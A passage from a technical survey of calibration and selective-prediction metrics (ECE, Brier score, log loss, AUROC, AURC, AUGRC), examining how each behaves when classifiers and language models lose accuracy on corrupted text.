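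A corruption suite gives some protection, provided that the researcher fits the constant on clean text and then freezes it. If BERT's confidence had always been 0.931, its clean accuracy, the ECE at each level would simply be the accuracy lost so far:

| Noise | ECE with a constant confidence of 0.931 | BERT's actual ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| 20% | 0.254 | 0.220 |
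| 30% | 0.415 | 0.291 |
| 40% | 0.559 | 0.321 |
| 50% | 0.620 | 0.301 |

This constant is a useful baseline for any severity curve because it shows the ECE of a model whose confidence doesn't react to noise. At 10% noise, BERT does no better than the constant. At 50%, BERT's ECE is less than half the constant's, so its confidence eventually responds to the damage, but not nearly enough. Refitting the constant at every noise level would bring its ECE close to zero across the whole curve.

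### The same ECE at different accuracies

A model's accuracy limits how large its ECE can be. If a model with accuracy $a$ is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most $1 - a$, because confidence can't exceed 1. This limit is 0.10 at 90% accuracy and 0.60 at 40%.

Without that restriction the limit is higher. The worst model would give a confidence of 1 to every wrong answer and $1/K$ to every right one. The wrong answers then contribute $1 - a$ and the right ones $a(1 - 1/K)$, so

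$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

For six classes, this gives 0.85 at 90% accuracy and 0.93 at 40%. A model would reach these values only if it were most certain exactly when it was wrong, so $1 - a$ is the more useful limit for an ordinary overconfident model.

Two overconfident models with the same ECE would appear at the same height on a severity curve, even if one model's confidence gives a much better warning of its errors. For example, a model that is 90% accurate with an average confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.09. Its confidence implies that 1% of its answers are wrong, when 10% are, which is close to the worst an overconfident model can do at that accuracy. A model that is 40% accurate with an average confidence of 0.49 also has an ECE of 0.09, but its confidence implies a 51% error rate when the actual rate is 60%, which is a fairly accurate warning.

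One way to see the difference is to compare the errors a model makes with the errors its confidence implies. For BERT on Emotion, again assuming overconfidence in every bin:

| Noise | Errors implied by confidence | Errors made | Ratio | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 1.4 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 16.5% | 2.5 | 0.099 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 32.2% | 3.2 | 0.220 |
| 30% | 19.3% | 48.4% | 2.5 | 0.291 |
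| 40% | 30.7% | 62.8% | 2.0 | 0.321 |
| 50% | 38.8% | 68.9% | 1.8 | 0.301 |

The ECE peaks at 40% noise, but the ratio peaks at 20%, which is probably the more dangerous level in practice. At 20%, a message with four altered words looks like careless typing, and BERT's confidence still averages about 0.90 even though a third of its answers are wrong. The ratio becomes unstable when a model's confidence implies almost no errors, so it should supplement the ECE.

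### Sampling error

So far we have treated the ECE as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of answers. Khan and Misri's simulations of perfectly calibrated models show a floor because the ECE uses absolute values, so every chance deviation adds to it.

To find the size of this effect, suppose that $n$ answers fall into $B$ bins of equal size and that the model gives each answer a confidence of $p$, which is also its true chance of being right. Each bin has $n/B$ answers, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)B/n}$. For a roughly normal error, the average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. This gives

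$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 items in ten bins, each bin has 30 answers. At 95% accuracy, the standard deviation of a bin's observed accuracy is 0.040 and the expected ECE is about 0.03. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.091 and the expected ECE is about 0.07. ECE could therefore rise by about 0.04 as corruption gets more severe, even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. These figures are slightly too high for real classifiers, whose confidence varies from answer to answer, but ECE still rises as accuracy falls. Halving this rise requires four times as many items.

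This bias matters most where the true calibration error is small. If a bin's true overconfidence is 0.30, chance makes the measured gap a little larger or smaller but doesn't change its sign, and the deviations average out. Sampling therefore inflates the measured error at mild corruption levels and hardly affects large values like BERT's 0.321.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating models with known calibration error and confidences copied from ten image classifiers. The bias grew as the true error shrank. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers only a miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable. They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but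 most text suites are clearly too small to detect a slight loss of calibration at their mildest corruption level.

### Binning

Binning also causes an error in the opposite direction. If a model is overconfident at 0.82 and underconfident at 0.88, both groups may land in the same bin and cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data a binned ECE is never larger than the true one. For a recalibrated image network on ImageNet, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large. (They too square the gaps, but report similar results for ordinary ECE.)

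With a single bin, ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Splitting bins can only raise ECE, towards the true value, but each split leaves fewer answers per bin and so increases the sampling error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, so no fixed number suits every test set.

Most studies use bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, which is a particular problem for corrupted text. On clean text, most answers from an accurate classifier fall in the top bin and the other bins are nearly empty. Noise spreads the answers out, so the effective number of bins rises with severity. For 300 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives an expected ECE of 0.010 if all of them are in the top bin at a confidence of 0.95, and about 0.055 if noise spreads them evenly over the eight bins from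 0.2 to 1.

Bins of equal count avoid this by moving the edges so that each bin has the same number of answers. They were consistently less biased in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. Berta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared 17 estimators on two-class tasks. They used real classifiers of tabular data with artificial labels, so they knew the true error. Equal-count ECE, the simplest improvement, was statistically tied with their own method. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. However, half of the classifiers had a true calibration error of 0.012 or less, so the comparison is more relevant to clean text than to accuracy collapse.

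### Debiased and smooth estimators

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each gap that chance would be expected to produce. For the squared version of calibration error, Kumar and colleagues analyse a formula from meteorology:

$$\sum_m w_m\left[\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,(1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m))}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a bin has 30 answers with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.24 / 29 = 0.0083, which leaves only 0.0017. Nearly all of what looked like overconfidence could be chance. The total can even be negative, which means that the data show no sign of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number itself.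 They also propose a correction for ordinary ECE, but without a similar proof.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, called the sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy never drops from one bin to the next. When used to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image models, the sweep led to the same choice as a more careful analysis in seven cases, compared with three for ordinary ECE. But it depends on a model's accuracy truly rising with its confidence. They justify this assumption for test data that resemble the training data, and it may not hold for corrupted text. If typos turn words into other real words, a model could be wrong most often when its confidence is high, and the sweep would treat that pattern as chance.

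None of these methods removes the jumps at bin edges. For example, a model might give 50 right answers with a confidence of 0.499 and 50 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.501. The ECE is 0.50 if a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, but 0 if they share a bin from 0.4 to 0.6.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving weighted average. At each point on the confidence scale, they average the difference between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving nearby answers the most weight. They then add up the absolute values along the scale. The program sets the width of the averaging window by searching for the width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so badly calibrated models get more smoothing (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). In the example with 100 answers, the smooth ECE is about 0.02, and small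 changes in confidence now change it only slightly.

V-ECE avoids bins in another way. It uses part of the answers to estimate whether confidence is too high or too low at each confidence level, and measures the error on the rest. If the estimated direction is wrong, the measured error can only be lower, so on average V-ECE doesn't exceed the true calibration error.

| Estimator | Fault it repairs | What remains |
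|---|---|---|
| Equal-count bins | nearly empty bins, and part of the sampling bias | cancelling within bins, jumps at edges |
| Debiased | most of the sampling bias | cancelling within bins, jumps at edges |
| Sweep | arbitrary number of bins | assumes that accuracy rises with confidence |
| Smooth ECE | jumps at edges, arbitrary bins | some sampling bias, and nearby errors can still cancel |
| V-ECE | upward sampling bias, arbitrary bins | tends to be too low |

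Where accuracy has collapsed, the choice of estimator matters much less. Smooth ECE is also at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and with unlimited data it never exceeds the true ECE. For a model that is overconfident throughout, all of these quantities are equal, so a better estimator would not remove the downturn in BERT's curve. Similarly, three estimators gave nearly the same calibration error for Chidambaram and Ge's image classifier before recalibration: 0.0942, 0.0944 and 0.0944. After temperature scaling had removed most of the error, they gave 0.026, 0.055 and 0.026.

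No estimator solves the problem of the uninformative model either, because a model whose confidence is always $1/K$ is calibrated. A more accurate estimate of its ECE would only be closer to zero.

### What users lose by trusting the model

The best argument for ECE is that people act on a model's probabilities. Someone who relies on answers with confidence above 0.8 needs those answers to be right often enough, however accurate the model is overall. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) supports this with a theoretical result that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts its probabilities has swap regret, meaning that no user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. This result holds at any level of accuracy.

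ECE also bounds the average loss from trusting an imperfectly calibrated model. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) gives the bound as the ECE, and *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) gives it as twice the ECE. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the safe bound is twice the ECE. Suppose a user gets 1 point for relying on a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. If the confidence is always 0.51 and the accuracy is 0.11, the user relies on every answer and averages 0.11 points, while rejecting every answer would have averaged 0.89. The loss is 0.78, nearly twice the ECE of 0.40.

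An ECE near zero guarantees that trusting the model does little harm, even on badly damaged text. But ECE only sets an upper limit on the loss, so a lower ECE doesn't always mean a smaller loss. Suppose BERT gave its average confidence to every Emotion message, and a user gained a point by acting on a right answer, lost a point by acting on a wrong one, and got nothing by ignoring the answer. At both 40% and 50% noise, the confidence is above 0.5, so the user acts every time. The average loss is 0.26 points at 40% noise and 0.38 at 50%. The loss is larger at 50%, even though the ECE is lower, because more of the answers are wrong.

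The guarantee is also hard to check. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls a measure testable if researchers can estimate it reliably from a limited sample, and actionable if a low value protects the people who act on the probabilities. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE is actionable but in many practical cases not testable. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, measures calibration over intervals of confidence, such as everything above 0.8. This suits systems that accept answers above a confidence threshold, because the developer mainly needs to know whether the accepted answers as a group are as reliable as their confidence implies.

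The model that always predicts $1/K$ causes no swap regret, but its users do no better than they would without it. In a less extreme case, *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a group of people to whom a classifier assigns a 0.6 risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated for that group, even if everyone in one half has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found hidden differences of this kind in image and language models, especially when the test data differed from the training data.

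Random typos could easily produce such a mixture. At the same severity level, a typo may damage "superb" in some film reviews and only "the" in others. If a classifier gives both kinds of review a confidence of 0.6, but gets only a fifth of the first kind right and nearly all of the second, its ECE can be zero. A user would still want to tell the two groups apart, which depends on whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

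## Proper scores and ranking measures at low accuracy

Proper scores and ranking measures both depend on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Proper scores, such as the Brier score and log loss, compare each probability with the outcome, so they penalize poor calibration and poor separation together. Ranking measures, such as AUROC, use only the order of the confidences. Both can mislead when accuracy is low, but for different reasons.

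In an invented example, two models answer the same 400 four-option questions at three severity levels. Both are 90% accurate on clean text, 60% at moderate severity and 30% at heavy severity.

| Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 300 answers at 0.95 (285 right), 100 at 0.75 (75 right) | same as A |
| Moderate | 200 at 0.95 (160 right), 200 at 0.75 (80 right) | 200 at 0.80 (160 right), 200 at 0.40 (80 right) |
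| Heavy | 100 at 0.95 (60 right), 300 at 0.75 (60 right) | 400 at 0.30 (120 right) |

Model A becomes more and more overconfident, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.50. Model B's ECE stays at 0. On heavily damaged text, B picks the same option every time, which is correct for 30% of the questions, and always gives a confidence of 0.30. Because this confidence never varies, it can't be used to distinguish B's correct answers from its wrong ones.

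### The Brier score

For the question "was the answer right?", the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

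The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest at $p = q$, which makes the Brier score proper. It is also strictly proper because no other report does equally well.

Grouping the answers by confidence splits the score into three parts. With $w_m$ for the share of answers in group $m$ and $a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{acc}_m - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

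Reliability is like ECE but averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher is better. The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate if their confidence varies. When groups contain few answers, chance inflates both reliability and resolution.

For Model A at moderate severity, reliability is 0.0725, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.2725. Model B has the same resolution and uncertainty but a reliability of 0, so its Brier score is 0.20.

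The Brier score's uncertainty term changes with accuracy, even when calibration stays the same. It is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, and returns to 0.09 at 10%. A forecaster that always reports the true accuracy at each severity level has exactly this Brier score. Its score rises and then falls as accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, although its calibration is always perfect and its resolution is always zero. For BERT on the Emotion messages, the uncertainty term rises from 0.06 on clean text to 0.25 at 30% noise, then falls to 0.21 at 50% noise. A drop in the raw Brier score between 30% and 50% noise could therefore come entirely from this term.

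The Brier skill score removes this effect by comparing the model with the ideal constant:

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the constant, and a negative score is worse than the constant. At moderate severity, model B scores 0.17 and model A scores −0.14. Model A's confidence does separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but its overconfidence lowers the score by more than this separation raises it.

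The skill score becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 0 or 1, because its denominator approaches zero. A model that always overstates its chances of being right by 0.09 would have a skill score of −0.03 at 50% accuracy but −0.82 at 1% accuracy. With 400 questions, 1% accuracy also means only four right answers, so the denominator is very uncertain.

Even a stable skill score doesn't show why a model falls short of 1. Perez-Lebel and colleagues decompose the loss differently, dividing what remains after calibration loss into grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. Irreducible loss comes from randomness that no model could predict. They point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have nearly optimal probabilities or poor ones, depending on how much of the loss is irreducible.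 On corrupted text, a falling skill score could mean that the model fails to use evidence that is still there, or that the typos have destroyed it. Measuring human readers' accuracy on the same texts would help distinguish the two causes.

### The multiclass Brier score and log loss

Many papers report a different Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all $K$ options:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

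where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 to 2, and with two options it is exactly twice the right-or-wrong version. With more options there is no fixed conversion, because the multiclass score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests ways of rejecting unreliable image classifications, uses the multiclass version for the classifier and the binary one for scores that estimate the probability of an error.

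Delaunay uses the multiclass Brier score. On clean HANS sentences, which have two possible labels, Tev1-0.8B scored 0.511, slightly worse than the 0.50 a model would get by giving each label half the probability. Halving 0.511 gives the binary Brier score, 0.256. At the model's accuracy of 66.3%, the uncertainty term is 0.223, so the skill score is −0.14. Temperature scaling lowered the multiclass score to 0.418, which raises the skill score to 0.06.

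The multiclass score makes raw severity curves easier to read when a classifier's full probabilities are available. Its uncertainty term depends on how common each correct label is, not on the model's accuracy, so the baseline stays constant under label-preserving corruption. With $K$ equally common labels, the baseline is $1 - 1/K$, or 0.75 for four options. The binary version is still necessary for models that give only a single confidence.

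Log loss, the other common proper score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option. In the right-or-wrong version, a right answer scores $-\ln p$ and a wrong one scores $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in its answer. This version has the same problem as the binary Brier score, since the log loss of the best constant confidence peaks at 0.69 when accuracy is 50%. As with the Brier score, the multiclass version has a fixed baseline, which is $\ln K$ when the $K$ labels are equally common.

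The two scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.99 has a binary Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.9999 the Brier score barely changes, but the log loss doubles to 9.2, and at 1 it is infinite. Researchers therefore set a minimum probability. *ShiftGuard* uses $10^{-15}$, which limits the log loss of any one answer to 34.5. A single error at that limit would add 0.09 to the average over 400 answers, so a few texts in which corruption has changed the correct answer could dominate the result. A paper that reports log loss should state the minimum probability it uses.

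### AUROC

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. On clean text, the example has 360 × 40 = 14,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 7,125 of them and ties in another 6,150, so the AUROC is (7,125 + 3,075) / 14,400 = 0.71.

At moderate severity, the AUROC is still 0.71 for both models, although accuracy has dropped by 30 points and Model A has become badly overconfident. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Lower accuracy changes the number of pairs but need not change this share. Any rescaling that keeps the confidences in the same order also preserves it, so replacing A's 0.95 and 0.75 with B's 0.80 and 0.40 does not change the AUROC.

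Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the first property with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 to its right answers and 0.4 to its wrong ones. An investor could use the second model to make perfect decisions by ignoring every prediction at 0.4. Its AUROC is 1 and the first model's is 0.5, yet ECE, the raw Brier score and log loss all favour the first. (The Brier skill score does favour the second, by 0.33 to 0.)

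Temperature scaling is only partly an exception to the second property. It can change the order of answers ranked by confidence when each question has three or more options, but not when each has two, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the options for one question have raw scores of 2, 1 and −5, and those for another have 2, 0.2 and 0.2. The confidences in the top options are 0.73 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but 0.61 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2, so the order flips.

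Studies disagree on how much temperature scaling improves the ranking of predictions by confidence. Galil and colleagues tested 523 image classifiers with 1,000 classes and found that it usually improved AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that it improves calibration but rarely changes the ranking enough to help. The number of classes probably explains some of the difference, and temperature scaling has less scope to reorder predictions in text tasks with only a few options.

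AUROC can also change with severity when the model's confidences stay the same. For example, a model might classify 100 film reviews, with a confidence of 0.95 on 90 easy ones and 0.6 on ten ambiguous ones. On clean text, it gets all the easy reviews and half the ambiguous ones right, for an AUROC of 0.97. If typos then make it misclassify 30 of the easy reviews without changing its confidence, the AUROC drops to 0.53, because 30 of the 35 errors now have a confidence of 0.95. A change in AUROC therefore depends on which answers are wrong as well as on how the model assigns confidence.

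For the same reason, researchers should compute AUROC separately at each severity level. Pooling all 1,200 of Model B's answers gives 0.81, higher than at any single level, because B is less confident on noisier text. The pooled figure is useful if clean and noisy texts arrive together, but it hides B's inability to rank its answers at all on heavily damaged text.

The main weakness of AUROC at low accuracy is imprecision. For a model whose confidence carries no information, with $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers, the standard error is

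$$\sqrt{\frac{n_r + n_w + 1}{12\, n_r\, n_w}}$$

and it is similar at an AUROC of 0.6. With 400 items, it is about 0.03 if 200 answers are right, 0.07 if 20 are right and 0.09 if only ten are. An AUROC of 0.6 based on 20 right answers has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.73, so the confidences may be no better than random. Collecting more wrong answers hardly helps, since the smaller group limits the precision.

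The AUROC estimate is also imprecise on clean text when a model makes very few errors, so it tends to be most precise in the middle of a severity curve. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and the AUROC is undefined. Delaunay's 27B model, for example, classified all 150 emergency notes correctly, which left no errors to rank.

### The risk-coverage curve and its area

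A system that can decline to answer will accept its most confident answers first. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows the curve for an image classifier with a 29% error rate. Accepting only the more confident half of its answers lowers the error rate to about 6%. If the classifier ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could accept 71% of its answers without error.

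AURC is the area under this curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. When several answers have the same confidence, *ShiftGuard* averages AURC over random orderings of those answers. Otherwise, Model B's result on heavily damaged text would depend on the order of items in the file.

A random ranking leaves the error rate the same at every coverage, so its AURC is $1 - a$. Geifman and colleagues show that a perfect ranking has an AURC of approximately

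$$\mathrm{AURC}^* = (1-a) + a\ln a$$

At 90% accuracy, the AURC ranges from 0.005 for a perfect ranking to 0.10 for a random one. At 30% accuracy, it ranges from 0.34 to 0.70. A perfect ranking at 30% accuracy scores much worse than a random one at 90%, so a rising AURC may show little more than falling accuracy.

Geifman and colleagues' correction, excess AURC, subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, but Galil and colleagues show that the result still depends on accuracy. A random ranking has an excess of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and peaks at 0.37 at 37% accuracy. The excess then falls to 0.15 at 5% and approaches zero as accuracy does, so a random ranking scores almost as well as a perfect one when accuracy is near zero.

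Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide the excess by its value for a random ranking:

$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{(1-a) - \mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

Normalised AURC gives 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one at any accuracy, although its denominator approaches zero as accuracy does. In tests of image classifiers on ImageNet-C and a second set of photographs, normalised AURC still got worse as accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this to the loss of accuracy rather than to a separate weakness in the confidences. The correlation alone can't establish that, because corruption that removes evidence could harm both accuracy and the confidences.

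They also report a measure that is easier to interpret, the coverage at which a model regains its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on clean images and 58.9% accurate at corruption level 2. Rejecting its least confident answers restored 80.8% accuracy on the remaining 52%. A better confidence measure, calculated from normalised raw scores, raised the coverage to 59%.

All versions of AURC give great weight to the most confident errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average loss in which each answer's weight is the negative natural logarithm of its fractional position in the confidence ranking. An error 1% of the way down has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for an error halfway down. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC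 gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. In a suite of corrupted text, items whose correct answer has changed would have the same effect.

Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), counts accepted errors as a share of all answers instead of accepted ones. An error at the very top of the ranking then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC can be written in terms of accuracy and AUROC:

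$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence methods on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking by design, so it is a poor measure of ranking when accuracy is close to zero. Its AUROC term has a weight of $a(1-a)$, which approaches zero as accuracy $a$ does. At 5% accuracy, a perfect ranking gives an AUGRC of 0.451 and a random one gives 0.475, so the error rate determines nearly the whole value.

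*UtilityBench* (2026) raises the broader objection that AURC and excess AURC treat all errors as equally harmful. It proves that two systems can have identical curves even when one makes much more harmful errors. The proof covers any metric that uses only the ranked sequence of right and wrong answers, so it also applies to AUROC and the usual form of AUGRC. For the emergency notes, these metrics would count mistaking a critical patient for a routine one the same as the opposite error.

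### The example through every metric

| Metric | Clean, both | Moderate, A | Moderate, B | Heavy, A | Heavy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brier score (right or wrong) | 0.083 | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.438 | 0.210 |
| Brier skill score | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −1.08 | 0 |
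| Log loss (right or wrong) | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.057 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.700 |
| Excess AURC | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.361 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| AUGRC | 0.031 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.313 | 0.350 |

At moderate severity, the two models have the same value on every ranking measure, and only ECE and the proper scores show A's overconfidence. At heavy severity, B does better on ECE, the Brier score and log loss, but A does better on the ranking measures.

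Which model is better depends on whether the user can allow for A's overconfidence. Suppose again that acting on a right answer gains a point and acting on a wrong one loses a point. Someone who takes the confidences at face value would act on all of A's answers, losing 0.40 points per question on average, and ignore all of B's, losing nothing. Someone who knows that A is overconfident could act only on its 100 answers at 0.95, of which 60% are right, and gain 0.05 points per question. No confidence threshold raises the accuracy of B's accepted answers above 30%.

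With some labelled noisy text, a developer could also recalibrate A. Replacing its 0.95 with 0.60 and its 0.75 with 0.20 would lower its Brier score from 0.438 to 0.18, below B's 0.21. No such adjustment can improve B, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

Between clean and moderately damaged text, Model A's excess AURC more than triples, but its AUROC doesn't change and its normalised AURC hardly does, so almost all of the increase comes from the fall in accuracy. The Brier skill score can mislead by rising when the ranking hasn't improved. Model B's score rises from 0.08 to 0.17 between the same levels with no change in AUROC, because a ranking of the same quality reduces the Brier score by a larger share when right and wrong answers are more evenly balanced.

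### Choosing metrics for a severity curve

A practical minimum is a single plot of accuracy and average confidence, the Brier skill score, and AUROC with bootstrap intervals. AURC or AUGRC is worth adding if the system will reject uncertain answers. In the table, $a$ is the accuracy at each severity level.

| Metric | What it measures | As accuracy approaches chance or zero | Baseline to plot beside it |
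|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | gap between confidence and accuracy | can reach zero for a model that only guesses | a constant confidence, fixed at the clean accuracy |
| Brier score (right or wrong) | calibration and separation combined | can improve below 50% accuracy without better confidences | $a(1-a)$ |
| Brier skill score | improvement over the ideal constant | 0 for calibrated guessing; unstable near zero accuracy, undefined at zero | 0 |
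| Multiclass Brier score | quality of the probabilities for all options | stays above its baseline if the model remains overconfident | $1 - 1/K$ for equally common labels |
| Log loss (multiclass) | the same, with severe penalties for confident errors | a few confident errors can dominate | $\ln K$ for equally common labels |
| AUROC | whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones | 0.5 for guessing; imprecise with few right answers, undefined with none | 0.5 |
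| AURC | average error rate among accepted answers | approaches 1 at zero accuracy, whatever the ranking | $1-a$ (random) and $(1-a)+a\ln a$ (perfect) |
| Excess AURC | distance from a perfect ranking | shrinks below 37% accuracy, even for a random ranking | $-a\ln a$ (random) |
| Normalised AURC | position between a perfect ranking (0) and a random one (1) | unstable near zero accuracy, undefined at zero | 1 |
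| AUGRC | average share of all answers that are wrong and accepted | approaches 0.5 at zero accuracy, whatever the ranking | $(1-a)/2$ (random) and $(1-a)^2/2$ (perfect) |

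## Calibration curves for models that generate answers

A classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, but a model that writes out its answer has no fixed list of options. Researchers therefore need another way to measure confidence, and their choice can change the shape of a severity curve.

### Where the confidence comes from

One source is the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Yadav and colleagues combine them with a geometric mean:

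$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the product is 0.56 and the confidence is 0.83. Taking the root prevents long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but it can hide a doubtful token. One token at 0.60 among twenty at 0.99 gives a confidence of 0.97, even if the doubtful token is the digit that decides the answer. Token probabilities also depend on wording, since a model can be sure of the answer but undecided between "18" and "eighteen".

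Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial models often don't reveal their token probabilities, whereas any model can state a number. But that number is also generated text, and may partly depend on how the prompt asks for it.

The third source is agreement among samples. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the answer comes back. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gives the usual formula for a main answer and $K$ extra ones:

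$$c = \frac{1 + \text{number of extra answers that match}}{K + 1}$$

If six of ten extra answers match, the confidence is 7/11 = 0.64. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which is low when most answers mean the same thing.

Measuring agreement between samples takes extra computation, and a model can repeat the same mistake across samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Corrupted text can also lead samples to agree on a wrong answer, because they all start from the same corrupted prompt. If a typo changes 13 apples to 31, the samples may all give the answer that is correct for 31.

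Delaunay tested the language model Gemma4-8B on clean text with two of these sources of confidence. In one test, the model chose an option letter, and he used that letter's token probability. In the other, the model wrote out both its choice and its probabilities.

| Dataset | Accuracy, token probability (%) | ECE | Accuracy, stated probability (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 68.7 | 0.286 | 85.3 | 0.045 |
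| HANS | 81.0 | 0.144 | 54.0 | 0.378 |
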